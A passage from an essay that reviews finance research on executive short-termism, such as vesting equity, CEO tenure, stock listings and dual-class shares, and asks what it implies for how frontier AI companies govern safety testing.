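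The chief executives could also profit before the quarter's results came out. Companies were more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance in quarters when more equity vested, and share prices rose by 2.5% on average after such guidance. Chief executives sold an average of about $958,000 of equity within 20 trading days of the guidance, so the price rise was worth about $24,000 to each of them on average.

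This seems a small reward for cutting investment by $1.8 million. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen reply that small sums influence wealthy people, and cite evidence that meeting fees of about $1,000 make directors more likely to attend board meetings. Guidance is also only one way to raise the share price. Still, the small reward is some reason to doubt that greed alone explains the cuts.

Boards might have timed vesting for quarters in which they expected fewer investment opportunities, but the researchers still found the cuts when they counted only awards granted at least two years earlier. Chief executives might also usually invest too much, and a coming share sale might make them drop wasteful projects. This explanation is harder to rule out because the researchers could see how much companies invested, but not whether the projects were any good.

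Indirect evidence suggests that managers cut investment when their equity vested because of short-termism rather than thrift. Companies did not become more efficient in other ways at those times. Some of the lost investment returned over the next three quarters, as one would expect if managers had postponed good projects, though this recovery was not statistically clear on every measure. The cuts were also smaller at companies with more large shareholders, who have more reason to look past a single quarter's earnings.

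The researchers also checked whether chief executives with more unvested equity invested more, as supporters of longer vesting might hope, and found no clear relationship. *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment* (Laux, 2011) offers a possible reason. An executive who would lose her unvested options if the board dismissed her may chase quick results to keep her job, so a long vesting period can make her more short-sighted.

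### Buying shares and companies

The prospect of selling shares can also encourage executives to take actions that can raise the share price quickly. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) studied two of these, share buybacks and takeovers of other companies, using monthly data from 2006 to 2015. It found that a one standard deviation rise in vesting equity increased the chance of a buyback that month by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 24.5%. The chance of announcing a takeover rose by 0.2 points, against an average of 5.7%.

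Buybacks and takeovers are easier to judge than investment cuts because researchers can track the shares afterwards. If a company buys its own shares and they then do badly, it paid too much for them, whatever caused the fall. After buybacks associated with more vesting equity, returns were 0.44 percentage points lower in each of the first two years and 0.19 points lower in the third. For takeovers, they were about a quarter of a point lower in each of the first two years. Chief executives also tended to sell their own shares soon after a buyback, which suggests they didn't think the shares were cheap.

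Bazaarvoice, a software company, bought its main competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012. Executives had written in internal messages that the deal would leave them with "literally, no other competitors". Bazaarvoice's share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. The US Department of Justice sued in January 2013 and forced the company to sell PowerReviews. The shares fell below $7, but the insiders avoided that loss on the stock they had sold. The deal also threatened to leave customers with less choice, and the company suffered for this only because a regulator stepped in.

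The average effects are much smaller than this case suggests, and the evidence is mixed. Edmans, Fang and Huang note that Moore (2020) confirmed the link between vesting and buybacks in a smaller sample of large companies but did not study later returns. They also cite Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2016), who found that companies that bought back shares to meet earnings forecasts reduced investment and employment, but that their shareholders were no worse off. In a 2012 paper on chief executives' employment contracts, Xu found that shorter horizons can lead to better takeover deals.

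### An accounting rule that made options vest early

In December 2004 American accounting authorities adopted FAS 123-R, a rule that required companies to count stock options as an expense. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price set in advance, so it becomes valuable if the share price rises above that level. The rule also applied to unvested options that companies had granted in earlier years. Companies could avoid the charge on these by letting them vest immediately, and 723 did.

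Companies chose whether to let options vest early, but the deadline for doing so depended on when their financial year ended. Those whose year ended between June and December had to do it in 2005, while those whose year ended between January and May could wait until 2006. Most had chosen their financial year long before, for unrelated reasons. Ladika and Sautner used this difference in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (2020) to test whether companies cut investment in the year their options vested early.

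Early vesting removed 78% of the incentives that chief executives had from unvested equity, and total investment fell by $14 million at the median company that sped up vesting. These companies then reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose temporarily. Over the next year, their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares.

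Because the deadline was close to random, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of companies that chose different pay. The size of the effect is less certain. In a 2014 draft, Ladika and Sautner estimated that capital spending fell by $3 million relative to the industry average, and the fall in research spending could have been due to chance. They also found that the companies' shares did about 14% worse than the market over the following two years, after adjusting for risk.

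The result applies only to companies that were willing to speed up vesting, which tended to have fewer large shareholders to monitor management. Companies that faced the rule early may also have cut investment to protect their reported earnings, regardless of when their chief executives could sell shares. Cronqvist, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *Limited Attention to Detail in Financial Markets*, found that investors valued companies less after the new expense reduced their reported earnings, even though their underlying profitability had not changed. This finding also gives some support to the finance chiefs who said that investors overreact to reported earnings. In Stein's model, managers damage their companies even though investors see through the inflated figures, but real investors may not always do so.

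### Does longer pay help?

Flammer and Bansal tested whether giving executives' pay a longer horizon helps companies, which evidence of harm from shorter horizons does not quite show. They studied shareholder proposals to link executives' pay to long-term results. A company where such a proposal wins 51% of the vote probably resembles one where it wins 49%, so a later difference between the two is likely to come from the proposal. According to a summary by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, the study found that the proposals improved companies' long-run performance.

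This is the most direct support for longer-term pay among these studies, but it comes from companies where the shareholder vote was close. American companies can usually ignore such votes, so a narrow win may matter partly as a signal to the board. Votes also can't be this close at Meta or Alphabet, because the founders hold shares with extra votes. FCLTGlobal describes the long-term effect of performance-linked pay on executives and companies as "rooted in theory rather than evidence". That is too sweeping given the vesting studies, but it is fair to say that little has been learned from making pay last longer.

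Unvested equity has a clearer effect on whether executives stay. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) used the same accounting rule in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*. When options vested early, chief executives could keep 33% more of them if they left, and the rate of voluntary departures rose from 5% to 21%. Some who left may have already been waiting to leave, so the rate might not have stayed so high. Because the same 723 companies appear in both studies, some of the cuts in investment may have come from executives who were already preparing to leave.

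For an AI company this effect could be useful or harmful. Unvested shares might keep an experienced head of safety from joining a rival. They would also make it more expensive for her to resign in protest, which is one of the few ways an executive can warn outsiders that something is wrong.

### From research budgets to AI safety tests

The investment studies measure cuts in research and equipment, but the worry about frontier AI is almost the opposite, that companies invest too much, too quickly, and test too little. Taken literally, the results suggest that an AI executive about to sell shares would spend less on research, which might slow the race among AI companies.

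But the cuts depend on what investors reward. Souder and Bromiley (2017) point out that managers expect the stock market to react badly to capital spending, at least at first, and well to research spending. They therefore argue that stock options could push the two kinds of spending in different directions. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that both fell, which counts against a clear split between them. Yet the rise in takeovers before share sales shows that executives with short horizons sometimes spend more. If investors welcome larger data centres and more capable models, an AI executive who wants a high share price next month has a reason to provide both.

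None of these studies could have detected a cut in safety testing, because company accounts usually report a single figure for research, which can rise while the part spent on testing falls. The closest item in the finance chiefs' answers is maintenance, which is also easy to postpone, and the effects of neglecting it may not show for years. A 2018 study by Van Alfen, which Edmans, Fang and Huang cite, comes a little closer. It found that vesting equity harmed companies' reputations with their customers.

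Delaying tests may also do more lasting harm than delaying investment. A company that puts off a factory for six months can still build it, and some of the investment lost around vesting dates did return. But if a company releases a model before finishing its tests, the model may already have done the damage the tests would have predicted by the time the company finishes them.

The companies in these studies also differ from AI developers. Investment cuts around vesting dates were generally weaker at younger and smaller companies, and in their 2014 draft, Ladika and Sautner found cuts only in industries with little competition. They suggested that a company with strong rivals might quickly go out of business if it reduced investment. By that reasoning, competition would discourage cuts to spending on more capable models, but not to spending on tests that customers never see. Vesting dates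 may also matter less to a founder whose shares vested long ago than to a hired executive.

Some evidence even suggests that executives become more cautious before a share sale. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen cite a 2015 paper by Salitskiy that links vesting equity to lower risk-taking. If that held at an AI company, short vesting might discourage risks that could sharply lower the share price before the sale, but it would do little about dangers that appeared only afterward. Apart from Van Alfen's work on reputation, these studies mainly measure effects on company spending, earnings and share returns, and none measures harm to outsiders.

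Researchers may soon be able to run a more relevant test, once several AI companies have listed. In other work, Edmans and co-authors found that chief executives move company news into the months when their equity vests and away from the months just before and after. If AI executives do the same, model releases should cluster before large vesting dates or the end of a lock-up. Researchers could check this, and could compare the published safety tests for those releases with the tests for other releases. They would need many releases to be confident, because a rival's launch can also bring a release forward.

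## Studies of how long executives and directors serve

In *The seasons of a CEO's tenure*, Hambrick and Fukutomi (1991) divided a chief executive's time in office into five stages. She first carries out the job the board hired her to do, and then experiments. In the third stage she settles on a lasting theme for the company, and in the fourth she brings the rest of the business into line with it, before a fifth stage they called "dysfunction".

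A new chief executive understands the business better each year, which benefits the company. But she also gains power, becomes less engaged and finds it harder to learn. Hambrick and Fukutomi therefore expected companies to do worse at the very start and very end of a long tenure. Roberto (2023) adds that leaders who stay too long become less open to dissent and take too much credit for success that owed a lot to colleagues or a booming industry. An AI company that keeps its chief executive for twenty years makes her live with more of the consequences of her decisions, but if Hambrick and Fukutomi were right, her later decisions may be worse.

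### When long service stops helping

Brochet, Limbach and colleagues tested the theory in a 2021 paper, which Limbach summarised in *CEO Tenure and Firm Value*. They followed companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies, from 1992 to 2017, and measured the ratio of each company's market value to the cost of its assets, including intangible ones such as past research. At the average company, this ratio rose for more than a decade after a chief executive took over and began to fall after about 14 years.

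A strong share price may help a chief executive keep her job, so the researchers also looked at sudden deaths between 1950 and 2017, whose timing is unrelated to company performance. Shares tended to fall when a chief executive died after a short time in office. They tended to rise after the death of a long-serving one, which suggests that investors expected a successor to do better. Fortune (2024) reports that the reaction turns positive after 13 years in office.

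Other estimates put the decline much earlier. Chief Executive's *How To Navigate Each Phase Of The CEO Journey* reports that companies' performance commonly stagnates or worsens around the fifth year. Investors should anticipate a decline in performance, so it is odd that share prices would peak nine years after it. The turning point seems to depend heavily on what researchers measure. Spencer Stuart, a firm that helps boards find new chief executives and so has an interest in the subject, built a five-stage model from performance data, but concedes that tenures are rarely alike.

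Brochet and colleagues found that value peaked earlier in fast-changing industries, such as those that spend heavily on research, and where the chief executive was harder to remove. This suggests that the leader of an AI company might peak well before 14 years. But value kept rising with tenure when the chief executive was young, and adaptable chief executives added value for 25–30% longer than others. OpenAI and Anthropic are both less than 14 years old, so their records are too short to show which pattern applies.

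Limbach thinks the results do not justify a fixed limit on tenure, because the peak varies so much and many chief executives leave before reaching it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Challenges of Succeeding a Long-Tenured CEO* (2023) is more open to term limits. It also questions pay contracts meant to keep chief executives longer, such as those with unvested shares, if performance does worsen with time.

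### The last years before leaving

A chief executive about to retire has a reason to cut research. Research spending reduces this year's profit, and perhaps her bonus, while any new products will arrive under her successor. Dechow and Sloan found in 1991 that companies spent less on research in a chief executive's final years, though the effect was weaker if she owned stock (described in Joo, Georgakakis and Sidhu, *CEO career horizon and innovation*, 2025).

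Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, found that companies tended to spend most on research and advertising in a chief executive's last years, the opposite of what they had expected.

When research spending falls before a chief executive leaves, the coming departure may not be the reason. A company in trouble may cut research and replace its chief executive at about the same time, and Murphy and Zimmerman (1993) concluded that poor performance explained most of the changes around a departure. Cazier (2011) found no cuts before retirement. According to Lammertink's master's thesis, *The CEO career horizon problem* (2022), Cazier attributed the earlier findings to bias from comparing different companies with each other. For example, chief executives close to retirement might tend to run older companies that never spent much on research.

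*R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* raises the more basic objection that companies publish their research spending, so a board can see a cut and respond. Cheng (2004) found that pay committees adjust a chief executive's pay as she approaches retirement to discourage her from cutting research. By Stein's reasoning, a departing AI executive would be more likely to shorten safety tests than to cut the research budget.

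*CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism* presents a model in which even the best contract leads a manager to manipulate results more in her final years, because by then her pay depends heavily on short-term performance. More shortcuts near the end of a tenure therefore would not prove that the board had written a careless contract.

Illness offers better evidence that a shorter horizon matters, because executives don't choose when to fall ill. Joo and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Aktas and co-authors that linked events such as a chief executive's serious illness to cuts in research. But a sick executive may also have less energy to argue for new projects.

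Some executives seem to look further ahead as they get older. But Cho and Kim (2017), in *Horizon problem and firm innovation*, used ten years of data on 681 American companies and found fewer breakthrough innovations under chief executives close to retirement. A 2019 study of power companies and renewable energy by Ortiz-de-Mandojana and co-authors found the reverse. Joo and colleagues tried to reconcile these findings using patents from 105 American oil and gas companies between 2003 and 2017. They treated renewable energy patents as radical innovation and patents for reducing pollution from fossil fuels as incremental. Companies had the most renewable energy patents relative to pollution patents when the chief executive was either far from age 70 or close to it, and the fewest in between.

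Joo and colleagues attribute the late rise to a wish to leave something of value to society. This is reassuring about AI only if the leaders of AI companies want to be remembered for their caution. A leader who wants to be remembered for building the first AI that surpasses people at everything has a reason to hurry before she retires.

### Investment over a chief executive's term

In *CEO Investment Cycles* (2016), Pan, Wang and Weisbach found that new chief executives tend to sell or close parts of the business, while established ones expand it. A 2013 draft by Pan and colleagues covers 5,420 changes of chief executive at 2,991 American listed companies between 1980 and 2009. Annual investment, measured as capital spending and acquisitions relative to the value of the company's existing property and equipment, was about 6 percentage points lower in a chief executive's first three years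 than later. That difference is about a quarter of the median rate of 24%, and roughly the effect of a recession. A company had a 21% chance of selling or closing part of its business in the year after a new chief executive took over, and a 14% chance seven years later.

A failing company may both fire its chief executive and sell assets, so Pan and colleagues looked separately at departures that poor results were unlikely to have caused. These included retirements after good performance and changes that left the rest of the top team in place. They found a similar pattern, although the result was not statistically clear when they looked only at the 130 departures caused by death or illness.

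The researchers attribute the early sales to the old chief executive's reluctance to admit mistakes. The extra closures in the first three years were of units that the predecessor had set up and that were in the lowest tenth by profit. New chief executives from the old management team closed fewer of these units.

The later expansion seems to come from the chief executive's growing control of the board. The longer she stays, the more directors have joined under her, and their share of the board explained the rise in investment better than her years in office did. To check that the board's composition was a cause, Pan and colleagues used directors' retirements, which have little to do with the company's prospects. Investors reacted worse to takeovers announced late in a chief executive's tenure, and her successor was more likely to get rid of business units she had started in that period.

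This finding matters more for frontier AI than the dispute over research cuts, because the worry there is that companies expand too fast. The hurried expansion in this study came from leaders who had been in office for years and had less and less to fear from their boards, even though it might look like the work of someone with a short horizon. The sample consists of ordinary listed companies, and the expansion was bad for shareholders but not necessarily for anyone else. Still, the study does not support the idea that a secure leader will slow down.

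### The time left on a contract

The number of years a chief executive has served doesn't show how much longer she will stay, but a fixed-term contract gives researchers an end date. Gonzalez-Uribe and Groen-Xu (2015) estimated in *CEO Contract Horizon and Innovation* that each additional year of contract leads to higher-quality innovation. To check that the contract was the cause, they used regulations that limit the length of such contracts. Chief executives with longer contracts put more money into exploratory research and gave their heads of research longer-term incentives. This is some of the most direct evidence that giving leaders more time changes what they work on.

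Xu's *The costs and benefits of long-term CEO contracts* (2011) used legal differences between American states to show that longer contracts lead to more investment. But they also make a chief executive harder to dismiss, and chief executives with longer contracts got more pay rises and perks. Overall, companies were worth about the same whether contracts were long or short.

Chief executives spent 20% more on capital projects in the first year of a five-year contract than in the last, according to Xu's figures as reported in the management magazine strategy+business. Investment fell by 8% in the second-to-last year and by another 9% in the final year.

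This could be compatible with Pan and colleagues' finding that investment rises over a chief executive's tenure, although the two seem to conflict. A chief executive builds up power during her tenure, but how long she can expect to keep it depends on her contract. She may invest more under each new contract than under the one before, and still cut back as each expires.

*CEO Turnover and Volatility under Long-Term Employment Contracts* (Cziraki and Groen-Xu, 2019) studied 3,954 fixed-term contracts. Chief executives were more likely to leave when their contracts were close to expiring, and whether they left then depended more on performance. The same chief executive also ran a riskier company when she had more time left on her contract. Cziraki and Groen-Xu interpret this as willingness to take on long-term projects whose results fluctuate along the way. At an AI company, the job security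 that lets a leader fund ten years of safety research might also encourage her to take a risk on a dangerous model.

### Directors who stay

Huang and Hilary (2018), in *Zombie Board*, found that companies' value and profits first rise with their directors' tenure, then fall. The quality of takeovers, financial reports and decisions on the chief executive's pay follows a similar pattern. They attribute this to directors learning on the job but eventually becoming too settled and too close to the executives they oversee.

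Learning on the job matters for directors of an AI company because a director who doesn't understand how the company tests its models can do little more than trust the executives' account. Directors need to read several risk reports to notice that a threshold has moved or that a promised test never happened. A director who leaves after two years may not see enough reports to notice either.

Loss of independence is harder to measure. A board of eight whose members have all served for ten years has the same average tenure as a board with four newcomers and four members who have served for twenty years, but only the second combines experience with members who have no past decisions to defend. It also matters whether a director joined before the chief executive. A director in her fifteenth year who helped to hire the chief executive may find it easier to challenge him than a newcomer he recruited.

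### Good results and long careers

Companies tend to keep chief executives who do well, which makes long service look better than it is. Suppose 100 people become chief executives on the same day. Half are good at the job and earn their companies a return of 12% a year, while the other half are bad at it and earn 4%, and nobody's performance changes over time. Chief Executive reports that half of all chief executives have left by the end of year six. If 40 of the bad ones and 10 of the good ones leave, the average return among those who remain is 10.4%, compared with 8% at the start. A researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that six years of experience had improved everyone.

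This may be why *Performance over the CEO Lifecycle* found that companies with longer-serving chief executives perform better overall. It also makes the late decline in company value more believable, since the weakest performers should have left by then. But luck could also produce a decline, because a mediocre executive who has several lucky years keeps her job, and her results then fall back even though she has not become more rigid.

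Long tenure can also be a result of long-term work. Glaeser, in *Investing in Innovation and CEO Termination*, studied companies affected by new tax credits for research. These companies invested more in innovation and became less likely to dismiss their chief executives, especially when the projects were longer. A researcher comparing them with other companies could therefore wrongly conclude that job security had led the chief executives to choose long projects. The companies also seem to have reassured their chief executives by making their boards less independent, which allowed more patience but weakened oversight.

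Findings on tenure are also harder to apply to founders, because most of the research covers large listed companies, where hired managers are the norm. A founder with most of the votes can stay for as long as she likes, so her tenure is weak evidence of her performance. Cummings and Knott, in *Outside CEOs and innovation*, found that returns on research spending decline under chief executives hired from outside, and suggest that outsiders often lack the technical knowledge to manage research. Many founders of AI companies are researchers, so their performance may decline more slowly. But the company's early mistakes are the founder's own rather than a predecessor's, and the early sales that Pan and colleagues describe suggest that chief executives are slow to admit their own mistakes.

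### Memory, responsibility and fixed beliefs

Long service could make an AI company safer in two ways. First, someone who was there when a model escaped its test environment knows why the company added a tedious safeguard, and is harder to persuade that it can be removed. Second, long-serving leaders have to deal with the consequences of their own decisions. If Ana Ruiz, the imaginary head of research, had expected to stay until 2036, when her model did its worst damage, she would have known she might have to explain the missing tests to the board, her staff and the police.

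But if Ana had stayed, she would also have had the most say over whether anyone investigated those tests. Her successor would not have that conflict of interest, and might gain by exposing the problem early and blaming her. A long-serving chief executive can be even harder to challenge, because she may have chosen most of the directors, and staff may be so loyal to her that the board can't use its formal power, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

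Fixed beliefs may be more dangerous in AI than in most industries because the evidence changes so quickly. A leader who decided in 2022 that models would not deceive their developers, or that a certain kind of test was adequate, may have built her reputation and much of the company's research on that judgement. Even if she is sincere and cares about the next century, she can be the last to notice that she was wrong.

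Promoting an insider to chief executive may help a company innovate but make it slower to abandon past mistakes. *New Dogs New Tricks* (Bereskin and Hsu, 2011) found that companies produced more patents, and more widely cited ones, in the three to five years after a change of chief executive, and that insiders did better than outsiders. But Pan and colleagues found that new chief executives were slower to drop their predecessors' failures if they came from the old team, or if the old managers kept a strong presence on the board. An AI company that promotes a deputy and keeps its founder as a director may therefore hold on to a flawed safety policy longer than one that hires an outsider.

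## Comparisons of public, founder-controlled and foundation-owned companies

A company's owners limit how far ahead its chief executive can plan, and frontier AI companies have very different kinds of owners. Founders control the listed companies that own Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories. Elon Musk's SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and listed that June. Anthropic has filed to list, with special share classes for its founders and its trust. A foundation oversees OpenAI. Economists have compared companies with these kinds of owners, mostly in other industries.

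### Before and after a listing

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, tested whether being listed makes companies invest less. They compared listed American companies with private ones, using records of more than 400,000 firm-years (one company in one year) from 2001 to 2011. Private companies invested substantially more than listed ones of the same size, in the same industry and with similar investment opportunities. When those opportunities changed, private companies' investment responded about four times as strongly. This is surprising because listed companies can raise money more cheaply.

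Evidence from Asker and colleagues suggests that listed companies respond less to new opportunities than private companies do because of short-termism, not because their managers prefer a quiet life. They measured how sharply each industry's share prices react to earnings news, because managers gain little from making earnings look better if the price barely moves. Where prices did not react, listed and private companies responded equally to new opportunities. As prices became more sensitive, listed companies responded less, while private companies' responses did not change.

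In the theory behind this test, managers may cut even investment that shareholders can see, because shareholders don't know how much the company should invest and low spending can look efficient. Publishing safety tests might therefore deter shortcuts less than Stein's model suggests if investors can see the testing budget but don't know how large it should be.

The comparison assumes that private companies face less short-term pressure. This is reasonable for a typical private company, which has few owners and is often run by one of them, but less so for Anthropic, which has relied heavily on outside investors.

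Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that completed a stock market listing with companies that filed to list in the same year but withdrew. Comparing a company with itself before and after listing can mislead, because companies may list just after a breakthrough, and the following years would then look worse even if listing had no effect. Companies often withdraw because the stock market falls while they are looking for investors. To estimate the effect of listing, Bernstein therefore used movements in the technology-heavy NASDAQ index during the two months after each filing, which affect whether a company lists but should have little to do with the quality of its research years later.

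Andrews (2013) summarised for Stanford's business school a study of nearly 2,000 companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003. The average quality of a company's patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40% in the five years after it listed, but did not change at companies that stayed private. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave a company that listed, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%.

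In a 2011 draft, Bernstein estimated the overall fall at about 50% and found no change in the number of patents, so the newly listed companies were still inventing but had turned to more conventional projects. They also bought more technology from others, and within five years more than a fifth of their patents came from acquisitions. *Want your company to remain innovative?* describes a separate study with a similar result, in which newly listed companies launched more innovations but less groundbreaking ones.

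Pressure from investors is one possible reason for the fall in quality. The fall was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had more protection from shareholders. But Bernstein could not rule out that inventors lost interest in difficult work because they had just become rich and now owned a smaller share of anything they invented. He also warned in *IPOs and Innovation* (2012) against concluding that listings are bad for innovation overall. The prospect of a listing may encourage people to start companies, and the inventors who leave may start more.

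An AI company that takes up more conventional research might be safer, if that makes it less likely to build something its own staff don't understand. Staff departures are more worrying, because the company may lose people who remember why it added a safeguard. It is hard to estimate the size of either effect from patents, since AI companies can keep important research secret.

### The deadline of a venture fund

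A private company still faces deadlines if venture capital funds own part of it. According to *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (Kaplan, 2017), a fund usually has about five years to invest its money and another five to eight to return it. A fund's ten-year life can stretch by three years, and often by more.

The pressure on a fund to sell its shares depends on how old the fund was when it bought them. A fund that buys shares in its first year can wait a decade, while one that buys them in its fifth year has about half as long. Two investors in the same AI company may therefore disagree about a listing even if they have the same view of its technology and risks.

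A venture fund that started in 2022 and invested in the company of Ana Ruiz, the imaginary head of research, would have to return its remaining money to investors by 2035, even with a three-year extension. Her model does its worst damage a year later. The pension funds that supplied the money may still own shares in the company through other investments in 2036. If so, they would bear some of the loss, though they had little say over how the venture fund invested their money.

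A fund's deadline doesn't always force the company to list, because the fund can sell its shares to another private investor. If the company does list, the fund can distribute the shares to its own investors instead of selling them. But a listing is usually the easiest way for many investors to exit at once, and when a company lists for that reason, the fund's deadline partly determines when it faces the pressures that Asker and Bernstein studied.

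### Investors who wait for profits

Kaplan thinks critics exaggerate the problem of corporate short-termism. Business professors and lawyers were already accusing American companies of it around 1980. If they had been right, the damage should have appeared by now, but Kaplan found corporate profits near their highest share of the economy since 1951.

If listed companies were neglecting good long-term projects, venture capital funds, which can wait ten years, should have found many of them and earned exceptional returns. Kaplan found no sign of this outside the internet boom of the 1990s. Funds that started between 2009 and 2013 had returned roughly 20% more in total than the same money would have earned in large American shares, and he argues that even this may overstate the opportunity.

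Investors have also funded companies through years of losses. Amazon and Tesla had high valuations through long periods when they used more cash than they earned. Only 4% of the more than 180 biotechnology companies that listed between 2013 and 2016 were profitable. Large companies did pay out over 90% of their profits to shareholders, and critics complain that companies spend their profits on buybacks instead of investment. But companies also raise money from shareholders and lenders, and the 2018 version of Kaplan's article puts the net payout at only around 20%.

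His argument about share prices is weaker. In a simple model, the ratio of a company's share price to its earnings is

P / E = 1 / (R − g)

where R is the return that investors require and g is the rate at which they expect earnings to grow. If companies were neglecting the future, g should be low, and so should share prices relative to earnings. In 2017 the ratio for large American companies, using average earnings over ten years, was 28.7, compared with a historical median of 16.1. That implies that R − g had fallen from about 6.2% to 3.5%. But Kaplan accepts that interest rates after inflation may have fallen by about three percentage points since the early 1980s, which could account for the entire difference without any change in expected growth. He replies that very low interest rates have usually gone with lower share prices, not higher ones.

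High profits are not conclusive evidence either, because nobody knows how high they would have been if companies had been more patient. Kaplan acknowledges that some of the largest technology companies now have market power, which can keep profits high even if a company invests too little. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* contrasts some of the same evidence with surveys in which companies required higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital justified.

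Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, accepts that some companies may be short-sighted but doubts that this matters much for the economy. Roe (2022) argues that findings about one group of companies, such as those whose executives have options about to vest, need not hold for the economy as a whole. If listed companies turn down a good project, a private company may take it up. According to Oxford Law Blogs' *Why Stock Market Short-Termism Is Not the Problem in the US* (2022), a review of his book, Roe finds that company-level studies are split about evenly on whether there is a problem, and he considers the sceptical ones more convincing. He also thinks that protecting executives from shareholders can make things worse, because executives may want good results during their own term and may expand the company just to make it bigger.

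These arguments are good on whether the American economy invests enough, but they are much less reassuring about AI accidents, because a careful company can take up a research project that a careless one has dropped but can't undo a catastrophe that the careless one causes. Investors who wait many years for profits also won't necessarily accept delays for safety. Semafor reported that the part of SpaceX that includes its AI model, Grok, lost $1.2 billion, and investors still bought the company's shares when it listed. Such patience lets a company develop AI faster than its own revenue would allow.

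Roe's most useful point for AI is that companies with long horizons can still harm outsiders. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022), he objects to blaming pollution and the mistreatment of workers on short horizons. A company that leaks toxins into the groundwater year after year may have an excellent long-term strategy, because the damage falls on other people. He writes of such practices, "Their long-term nature makes them more objectionable, not less." He therefore expects longer horizons in the stock market to do little or nothing about climate change.

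### Founders who keep the votes

Many founders protect themselves from impatient shareholders by issuing dual-class shares, which give the founder more votes per share than public investors. A common arrangement gives the founder ten votes a share and everyone else one. A founder with 13% of the shares then has about 60% of the votes, which is roughly Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta. He would keep a majority of the votes as long as he held more than about 9% of the shares.

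Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta allows him to invest for the long term but doesn't require him to. He has spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality, despite objections from some investors, and has since turned the company towards building superintelligent AI. Few hired chief executives could have kept funding virtual reality for so long or changed direction so quickly.

*The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) estimates that about 35% of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 gave some shares more votes than others, up from about 10% in 2000, and that founder-led technology companies account for most of the recent increase. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026), which uses a slightly different count, puts the 2025 figure at 41% and reports unequal voting rights at 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed that year. Founders tend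 to get extra votes when they have more bargaining power than investors, and *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) suggests that plentiful capital has made it easier for them to dictate terms.

Investors in these companies have often earned good returns at first. Ritter compared the three-year returns of companies that listed between 1980 and 2024 with those of older companies of similar size and valuation.

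| Companies that listed | Number | Three-year return compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 18.6 points higher |
| Technology, one class | 3,025 | 2.4 points lower |
| Other industries, dual-class | 615 | 12.1 points lower |
| Other industries, one class | 5,304 | 13.8 points lower |

The technology figures may be weaker evidence for founder control than they seem, because a few enormous successes can lift an average, and founders of the most promising companies may be the ones who can insist on extra votes. Three years may also be too short to see the disadvantages of founder control.

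Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), in *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, followed companies for longer. In a 2022 draft, Cremers and colleagues matched 563 dual-class companies with 563 that had a single class of shares. The companies in each pair were in the same industry, had listed within two years of each other and had broadly similar total assets. Where several companies qualified as a match, they chose the one with the closest profitability. They compared the companies' Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets.

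At the end of their listing year, dual-class companies had an average ratio of 3.20, compared with 2.81 for the others, a premium of 14%. The premium had disappeared after about five years. After seven to nine years, dual-class companies were worth less than their counterparts, and the gap settled at about 0.2.

The initial premium was largest where a fairly young founder still held a top job, which fits the idea that extra votes protect a founder with an unusual plan from investors who don't yet understand it. Over time the plan succeeds or fails, and the founder's share of the company usually shrinks faster than her share of the votes. A founder with 13% of the shares bears only 13 cents of each dollar a bad decision costs the company. Companies in which this gap between ownership and votes widened after the listing lost more value.

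A founder has little reason to give up dual-class shares once they start to lower the company's value. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and giving every share an equal vote would raise its value by 5%. A founder who owns 13% of the company would gain $6.5 billion but lose control. Cremers and colleagues found that only about a fifth of dual-class companies moved to equal votes within ten years of listing, and that these changes became rarer as companies got older.

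The paper therefore gives some support to a sunset, a rule that ends special votes unless the other shareholders agree to extend them, with the vote held seven years after the listing. But in two of the paper's three main checks, the discount did not appear until year nine, so a seven-year sunset might remove some founders too early. A founder facing a vote in year seven would also have a strong reason to want a high share price in year six. Chief executives on fixed contracts cut investment as the end date approaches, and a sunset might have the same effect on founders.

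All of this evidence could also arise because companies with high valuations are the ones that can list with unequal votes, and those valuations then fade for unrelated reasons. Kim and Michaely (2019) found that mature dual-class companies also fell behind in profit margins, innovation and labor productivity, which makes it harder to attribute the pattern to share prices alone. Adams and Ferreira still consider the research on the value of dual-class shares inconclusive.

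One study found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer than others. Cremers and colleagues did find that founders stay longer at dual-class companies, but they counted any leadership role, including a board seat. Of the founders who held a top job when their company listed, 88% at dual-class companies still had a leadership role eight years later, compared with 76% elsewhere. By then, the dual-class founders had sold 19% of their original holdings, and the others 25%. Extra votes seem to go with somewhat longer commitments, though founders who already meant to stay may have been more likely to ask for them.

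Meta listed in May 2012 and is now about twice as old as the average company was when the discount appeared. A sunset could have given its other shareholders a say over Zuckerberg's control before he made his largest investments in AI. It is unclear whether that would have made Meta's AI safer, because outside shareholders could have stopped a reckless founder or overruled a cautious one who delayed a profitable model. Tobin's Q measures what a company is worth to its shareholders, so none of these studies can show which is more likely.

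### A million people on Mars

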